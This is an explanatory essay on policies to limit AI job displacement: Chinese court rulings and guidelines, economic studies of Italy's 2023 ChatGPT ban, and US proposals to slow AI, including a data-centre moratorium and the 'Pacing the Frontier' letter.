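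Zhou won his case but had still not found a job more than a year after his dismissal, according to the commentator 斯凯有话说 (2026) in *观察｜AI时代，不敢裁员也不愿招聘*. He is 35, an age at which many Chinese technology companies consider applicants too old. If he did receive both the offer and the award, they would replace nearly two years of his old pay, which is generous for someone who finds work quickly but not for someone whose career has ended.

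Other workers remain anxious too. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) describes Elowen Wu, an economics graduate who interned at an AI start-up and was frightened by how much the technology could do. She thought legal protection was necessary, but she was competing for a limited number of jobs, and nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 could not find work that June. The report also quotes Eli Friedman, a labour scholar at Cornell University, who doubts that the Chinese state is able or willing to enforce its labour laws rigorously.

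Some companies are cutting staff in ways the rulings do not cover. A 26-year-old contractor in Hangzhou told reporters that the internet company she worked for began quietly dismissing contractors in March 2026, after ordering staff to use AI agents. The company was also hiring fewer graduates, according to The Daily Herald's *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs in AI adoption*. 斯凯有话说 describes a manager leaving a vacancy unfilled for three months to see whether the team can manage with AI. If it can, the post is eliminated.

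The commentator blames the court rulings for this pattern. The rulings may have contributed, but American employers also reduced junior hiring in AI-exposed work, even though they face no comparable law. China's weak economy would also hold back hiring regardless of the rulings.

### Who gains and who loses

The United States has better evidence on how dismissal rules affect hiring. Starting in the 1970s, courts in many states recognised exceptions to employers' freedom to dismiss workers without giving a reason. They did so at different times, so economists could compare states with and without each exception.

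*The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (Autor, Donohue and Schwab, 2006) found that one of these exceptions reduced the share of people in work by 0.8–1.7%. It let a staff handbook or an employer's past conduct count as a promise not to dismiss people without good cause. At first the loss fell mainly on women, younger people and the less educated, who change jobs often and so depend most on new openings. Later it fell more on older and better-educated workers, who were the most likely to sue. Two other exceptions had no clear effect on employment.

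This suggests that the Chinese rulings will help established staff, especially those with long service, since the penalty rises with each year worked. Graduates and others looking for work are likely to lose out. The later American result suggests that rules protecting mid-career professionals like Zhou in their present jobs may also make the next employer more reluctant to hire them.

The effect in China could easily be smaller than in the United States. Chinese employers already needed a lawful reason to dismiss someone, and the rulings only established that replacing a worker with AI does not automatically count as one. Chinese employers can also work out the penalty in advance, whereas American companies had to guess what a jury might award.

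An employer might hire a graduate expecting a 50% chance that AI will take over her job after four years. If the employer then dismissed her unlawfully, it would owe her double severance, an extra four months' pay. The expected extra cost is two months' pay over 48 months of work, or about 4% of her wages. That could discourage some hiring, but it is too little to explain a general freeze. The employer could avoid even this cost by hiring her on a fixed-term contract and letting it expire.

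### The case for and against

The strongest argument for the rulings is that they improve workers' bargaining position, even for those who never go to court. Workers who might win double severance have a reason to refuse the ordinary amount and ask for more money, a transfer or training. The employer's duty to look for another job for them inside the company may also save some careers. German manufacturers kept many of their existing workers by moving them to other jobs when they installed robots.

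Through double severance, the rulings also make employers bear part of the loss from a dismissal, which in Levy Yeyati's model falls on other jobseekers as well as the dismissed worker. But the payment depends on the worker's length of service, not on how many other people are looking for work, so it is no higher during a wave of layoffs, when dismissals do the most harm.

The law gives workers less time than it seems to, because the formal notice period is only 30 days. Zhou's dispute lasted more than a year, and a worker without savings may have to accept the first offer rather than wait that long for the money.

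The argument against the rulings is that they could discourage hiring and make the jobs that employers do offer less secure. In *Outsourcing at Will* (2003), Autor found that American court rulings limiting employers' right to fire at will explained up to a fifth of the growth in temporary agency work between 1973 and 1995. Chinese companies could respond similarly by replacing permanent posts with contract work, and contractors would be the first to lose their jobs when AI improved.

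Restricting dismissals may also harm firms. Autor, Kerr and Kugler (2007) found in *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* that American dismissal rules reduced the number of new firms and made existing ones less efficient. Firms also invested in more equipment per worker, which suggests that protecting staff may encourage employers to automate future job openings instead of filling them.

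The rulings probably burden small companies most. A large employer can usually move a displaced cashier to another job, but a firm with ten employees may have none to offer. If it is losing customers to rivals that use AI, it may have to choose between paying double severance and keeping someone it can't afford. Workers may also collect very little severance if their employer goes bankrupt.

### Slower adoption and earlier notice

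In October 2026 China's central government went further than the courts. In guidelines published in full in 中国政府网's *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), it asked officials to introduce AI first where work is dangerous or labour is scarce, and to control its pace carefully in industries that employ many people. It also called for employment risk assessments of projects in regulated sectors that could cause large job losses. It encouraged companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which workers get advance warning and help finding other work before AI replaces them.

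A buffer period would give workers time before they lose their pay, which compensation after a lawsuit cannot do. But it is voluntary, and the guidelines don't set a minimum length, a penalty for ignoring it, or a measure of how slow adoption should be. In Yicai's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*, Wei Qijia, a researcher at a government institute, suggested regulating displacement that brings society no corresponding benefit. That would target "so-so" technologies, but officials would have to identify them before companies used them.

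## Italy's ChatGPT ban and American proposals to slow AI

Italy briefly restricted an AI system itself, whereas Chinese courts limit dismissals but leave companies free to use AI. On 31 March 2023 OpenAI cut off ChatGPT's Italian users after the country's data-protection authority found that the service broke European privacy law. It restored access on 28 April, having added an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. The ban was unrelated to jobs, but it came without warning and applied only in Italy, so economists could compare Italians with people in nearby countries. It remains the best-measured national ban on an AI system.

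### What the ban did to programmers

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied the records of more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

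That figure covers only releases, the finished versions of a program that developers publish for others to download. On a normal day, about 24 in every 1,000 developers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, and the ban lowered that to about 12. Their total activity on the site did not measurably change. Developers who listed no organisation showed no clear effect.

Italians meanwhile searched more often for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a computer appear to be in another country, and more of them used Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had probably lost the two days to finding a way around the ban.

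A year later the same economists replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They compared over 36,000 GitHub users in four countries in the weeks before and after the ban, and found no overall change in output. Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. The share who did any productive work on a given day rose from about 23% to 25%, and project owners accepted more of these users' proposed changes. Experienced users closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and similar routine requests), but that result was only marginally significant.

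Beginners may have gained from the ban because ChatGPT made so many mistakes. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. AI systems are now far better at programming, so a ban today would be unlikely to help beginners in this way.

### What investors feared

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines the ban's effect on share prices. During the ban, Italian firms whose work ChatGPT could do or assist lost about 9% of their value relative to less exposed firms, after adjusting for how similar companies elsewhere in Europe performed. Smaller and newer firms did worst, which suggests that ChatGPT had been helping them catch up with larger rivals. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly.

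A 9% fall is too large to reflect a month of lost business. If investors value a firm at 15 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit should lower its price by only about 0.6%. Investors probably feared that Italy or the European Union would restrict AI for years. The exposed firms' shares had not noticeably rebounded two months after the service returned, which is consistent with that fear.

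### Why a month says little about jobs

None of these studies measured employment, and the ban was too short to change it much. A firm that expected ChatGPT back within weeks had no reason to hire anyone in its place. ChatGPT had also been public for only four months, so there was very little displacement to prevent. Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable effect on Danish workers who used chatbots even two years after ChatGPT's release. The ban also covered only one product, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout.

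The Italian case is more useful as evidence about enforcement. Individuals bypassed the block within days, but many companies forbid VPNs on their networks, so the ban probably restricted large employers more than freelancers. A law that fined employers for using AI in a particular job would be harder to evade than one that blocked a website, but it still couldn't stop customers from buying the finished work in another country.

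### What the American proposals are for

The most prominent American proposals of 2026 would slow AI development or prepare to slow it, and several are not mainly about jobs.

In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI. The ban would also cover expansions of existing centres, and would last until Congress passed comprehensive laws on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Among other things, those laws would have to prevent job displacement and share AI companies' wealth with the public (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*).

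The bill's supporters have described its purpose in different ways. The official announcement calls it a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". Sanders promised a moratorium "until we protect working people", in a post quoted in Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The bill is unlikely to pass either chamber, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

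Sanders's evidence on jobs is weak. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff, 2025) warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, including the jobs of 64% of accountants and 47% of truck drivers. The staff produced these figures by asking ChatGPT which tasks in federal job descriptions machines could do. At best, the figures measure how exposed jobs are to AI. They don't account for what the machines would cost, how fast employers would adopt them or what new work might appear.

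No law could prevent all displacement, so in practice the moratorium would last until Congress agreed on a package that it considered good enough. It is best understood as a source of bargaining power. Bernstein and Bloom (2026), in *The Data Center Pause We Need*, make the bargain explicit. Jared Bernstein was an economic adviser to President Biden, and Ron Bloom helped lead the Obama administration's rescue of the car industry. They would use a pause to negotiate three things:

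1. Project labour agreements, which set pay and working conditions before construction starts and rule out strikes.
2. Enforceable benefits for the places that host data centres, such as cheaper electricity and water and money for schools.
3. Over a longer period, more American-made equipment.

In 1960, Pacific dockworkers gave up work rules in exchange for a guaranteed income. Office workers had nothing comparable to trade. A pause would create something to trade, because AI companies badly want permission to build. But towns and construction unions hold this bargaining power, not the workers whose jobs AI threatens. Bernstein and Bloom also call for "meaningful protections" for workers affected by AI, but their three-part deal includes none. It would directly benefit electricians but not displaced bookkeepers.

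On 28 July, 1,134 staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI later, but did not call for a slowdown now. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, lists Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

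According to The Decoder, the signatories believe that AI companies are close to automating AI research, and that systems could then improve faster than people can understand or control them. They want the option of taking more time to deal with "emerging risks", improve security and strengthen oversight. Those risks could include job losses, but the letter is mainly about safety. Lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws raised the same concern in a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). They called on the companies to agree on a pace among themselves to prevent a catastrophe.

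Anthropic, Amodei's company, treats jobs largely as a separate problem. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) warned that AI might become a general substitute for human labour, with effects that many people would find hard to absorb, and described sharing the gains as the central challenge. The framework's proposals include some form of wage insurance and an investment account for every American, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026).

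| Proposal | What it would restrict | Main stated aim | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Building and expanding data centres | Safety, jobs, energy costs and the environment | When Congress passes new laws |
| Bernstein and Bloom | New data centres | Good construction jobs and benefits for host communities | When companies agree to terms |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Keeping advanced AI under control | – |
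| State lawmakers' letter | Development, by agreement between companies | Preventing a catastrophe | When safety research has overtaken the race to build AI |

The government has already held back new AI models for security reasons. In 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). Those restrictions applied to specific new models, so employers could keep using older ones.

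### Slowing development and slowing adoption

A limit on development would also leave employers free to automate with existing AI. People use it for far less work than it could in theory speed up, so employers could keep automating for years even if every company stopped improving its models tomorrow.

A simple example shows how this affects the timing of job losses. Suppose AI can do 30% of the work in an occupation and employers have automated 10%. The share AI can do rises by 10 percentage points a year, and each year employers automate a fifth of the work that AI could do at the start of the year but they hadn't yet automated. The table compares a two-year pause in development with a two-year rule that halves the speed of adoption.

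| Share of work automated after | No restriction | Two-year development pause | Two-year adoption limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14.0% | 14.0% | 12.0% |
| 2 years | 19.2% | 17.2% | 14.8% |
| 3 years | 25.4% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| 4 years | 32.3% | 23.8% | 29.5% |
| 5 years | 39.8% | 29.0% | 37.6% |

The development pause changes nothing in the first year, because employers are still working through what AI could already do. Its effect comes later and continues after the pause ends. The adoption limit works immediately, but AI keeps improving, so a backlog of work that could be automated builds up. In the year after the limit ends, employers automate 7.0% of the work, compared with 6.2% that year without the limit. The same thing happened more severely under the hypothetical 12-year ban, when the whole decline arrived at once.

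The pause works well in this example only because progress stops. If companies kept improving their models privately and released two years of progress on the day the pause ended, employers would automate 6.6% of the work in the following year instead of 2.6%. A ban on new buildings could have a similar result, since researchers would still look for ways to get more out of their existing computers.

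A development pause would therefore do little for today's graduates. If AI is one reason employers hire fewer of them, it is AI that companies have already released. Experienced staff would have more to gain, because their jobs depend on what the next few generations of AI can do. A pause would also matter more if *Pacing the Frontier* is right that automated research could greatly speed up AI progress. Job losses might then come fast enough to overwhelm retraining, as in Levy Yeyati's model.

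### Dearer computing

A moratorium on data centres would also affect existing AI, because companies need computers to run their models as well as to train them. With demand growing and capacity fixed, the price of using AI would rise until some customers stopped using it.

If computing became more expensive, the first customers to stop using AI might not be the ones replacing workers. Suppose three uses of AI each need computing that costs $1,000 a year. The first replaces a clerk and saves $30,000, the second helps an accountant check her work and is worth $4,000, and the third drafts marketing emails and is worth $1,500. If the price rises to $5,000, only the use that replaces the clerk is still worth buying.

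The opposite could also happen, because an AI agent that works all day uses far more computing than a person who asks a few questions. If replacing the clerk took $20,000 of computing, a fivefold price rise would bring that to $100,000, much more than it costs to employ him. A limit on computing would thus protect workers who take a lot of computing to replace, and might harm those who use AI as a cheap tool.

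A moratorium would also let companies that already own data centres, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, charge the higher price for computing. It would protect them from new competitors, although Sanders presents his bill as a challenge to these firms. The croppers' attacks on small workshops in Yorkshire likewise left the biggest mills with an advantage. A tax on computing would instead raise money that the government could spend on displaced workers.

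### Construction workers and the risk of recession

The first people to lose work under a moratorium would be those who build data centres. Bernstein and Bloom estimate that American data centres could need more than $1 trillion of building materials and equipment over about ten years, and perhaps another $3 trillion of chips and servers.

Only a small part of a data centre's cost goes to American construction workers. By the same estimates, chips and servers account for 60% of the cost, and the United States imports well over 95% of its servers. Labour makes up just under half of the remaining 40%, so a $10 billion data centre would involve nearly $2 billion of construction labour. If each worker costs $100,000 a year, that would employ about 5,000 people for almost four years.

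Construction unions have threatened to withhold support from candidates who oppose these projects. Their members could probably find other work more easily than most displaced workers because, according to Brookings, the United States is short of skilled tradespeople. That would change if the moratorium caused a recession. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* that when an interviewer asked Sanders about this risk, he replied that companies should perhaps have considered it before investing so heavily in a technology that might be very dangerous.

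A law that stopped the AI industry from growing would probably reduce American output directly by less than the lost spending, because so much of that money goes on imported chips and servers. Such a law might well also make share prices crash, which could do more damage than the lost construction.

Even a moderate recession would hurt the people the bill is supposed to protect, because workers lose much more from a layoff when unemployment is high. Meanwhile, the moratorium would prevent few of the dismissals caused by AI in its first year.

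### Computers that move abroad

When workers in the West of England kept machines out of their towns, clothiers sent cloth elsewhere for finishing. Data centres can also move, but with a different result for workers. An insurer in Ohio can use an AI model running in Canada about as easily as one running next door. If American companies built their data centres abroad, the United States would lose the construction jobs, and its office workers would still compete with the same AI.

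To address this problem, Sanders's bill would ban exports of AI chips and other computing hardware to any country without similar protections, including China. But much of the hardware never passes through the United States. Bernstein and Bloom note that Taiwan alone supplies the country with roughly $86 billion a year of the assembled equipment that data centres need. A ban would have to cover hardware that Taiwanese factories sell to other countries, which would require either Taiwan's cooperation or American rules that apply to foreign-made goods.

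If the controls failed, foreign companies could eventually have better and cheaper AI than American ones. American firms that sell software or financial services abroad would then lose business and cut some of the jobs that the moratorium was meant to save. Hospitals and other employers that serve local customers would be much less affected.

Staff at the AI companies start from the same problem. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they accept that no single company can risk slowing down by itself, so their letter asks for an international effort. An agreement between the leading countries would remove most of the incentive to relocate, but it would be much harder to reach than an American law and would need a way to check for cheating.

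### The arguments over waiting

ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* forcefully attacks efforts to protect jobs from AI. It targets the paper on pro-worker AI by Acemoglu and colleagues, which is more about steering AI towards tools that help workers than about slowing it down, but the think tank's main arguments apply to both. It argues that living standards rise largely because people learn to do old work with less labour, and that many of the jobs machines could take over are dull or physically damaging. It also argues that a country that suppresses labour-saving technology will "lose investment, production, and jobs to countries that do not", so its workers won't be protected.

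ITIF also argues that displacement is usually temporary. It cites a federal survey of people who had lost a job they had held for at least three years. About 66% were working again, including 74.5% of those aged 25 to 54, and most of those who had found full-time work earned at least as much as before.

That last figure understates the losses because it compares people's new pay with their old pay, and many of them would have had raises if they had kept their jobs. Davis and von Wachter compared displaced men with similar men who kept their jobs, which accounts for those raises, and found large losses that lasted for decades. ITIF acknowledges that displacement hurts and recommends better training, but the Swedish workers who spent the most time on courses still fell well behind. ITIF's argument about investment is stronger. It applies fully to an American moratorium, but much less to an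 international agreement or to a rule about a service that customers must buy locally.

Supporters of slowing AI can reply that governments will lose the option if nobody prepares for it. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without groundwork, governments may be unable to coordinate at all or may have to use much worse methods. The same reasoning applies to jobs. Economists still disagree about how much AI contributed to a fall in junior hiring that began four years ago, and a government that waits for a clear answer may get it only after employers have reorganised their offices.

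Brookings argues that disruption has been limited so far mostly because it is difficult to change how organisations work, and that labour law, union power and the price of AI have played little part. This is a concern because, if AI agents become easy to install, nothing else is in place to slow employers down. But it also suggests that a general restriction would have achieved little up to now, because adoption was already gradual.

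The case for preparing to slow AI is considerably stronger than the case for stopping data centres now to protect jobs. Preparation costs little and could be valuable if progress speeds up. A moratorium would have immediate costs, and its benefits to workers would arrive late and depend on laws Congress has not yet written.

### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

Brookings sorts the alternatives into four groups, which it calls brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Brakes limit the automation of jobs and are meant to leave AI development and most other uses of AI alone. Steers influence the choices of workers and employers, buffers help people who lose income, and shifts are deeper changes in the role of work and the ownership of wealth.

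Some American states already limit how AI can be used. In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Bills in other states would do the same for jobs including journalism and truck driving. California requires human judgement in some sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer will pay for treatment, and several states have passed similar laws. Many of these rules exist at least partly to protect consumers.

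A rule that reserves a whole job for humans resembles New Jersey's gasoline law, and could keep the job open to new workers as well as current ones. It should work best where the state licenses the workers or pays for the service, as with college teachers. It will be weaker in mental health care, because someone who asks a general chatbot for advice may never look for a therapist. Rules that only require a human decision protect fewer jobs, because if software prepares each insurance case, one person may be able to approve as many in a day as ten people used to.

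Unions could also negotiate limits on the use of AI, as Hollywood's screenwriters did after their 2023 strike. But fewer than 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings finds that the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to be members.

The most promising steering policy for people entering the workforce is to train many more of them for skilled nursing and the building trades, which are short of staff and less exposed to AI. A school-leaver who chooses nursing over accounting gives up little, whereas a 50-year-old accountant who switched would give up most of a career. Young Germans made a similar change when factories stopped hiring them. Other steering policies would act on employers. New York lawmakers have proposed taxing companies that replace workers, or denying those companies subsidies, but such measures would be as hard to define as a tax on automation.

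Buffers have an advantage over a moratorium when nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate. Benefits for displaced workers cost little if few people are displaced, while a moratorium costs the same whether or not AI would have taken anyone's job. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the think tank Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the speed and scale of job losses is no excuse for failing to pass measures that can help workers today. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* questions whether a programme that only temporarily replaces part of a worker's pay could support millions of people at once.

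Unemployment insurance and wage insurance don't help a graduate who has never had a job, but Brookings' shifts would. A public wealth fund, for example, could pay every citizen a share of AI companies' profits without requiring proof that they had lost a job to AI. But the payment would be the same for everyone, and $1,000 a year would replace only 2% of a $50,000 salary.

Several of these policies would need better information about how AI is affecting jobs. Bills in Congress and various states would require companies to disclose layoffs caused by AI. Disclosure would help identify existing workers who lost their jobs to AI, although employers could blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, or blame something else to avoid criticism. It would also miss most of the decline in junior employment, which has come from reduced hiring.
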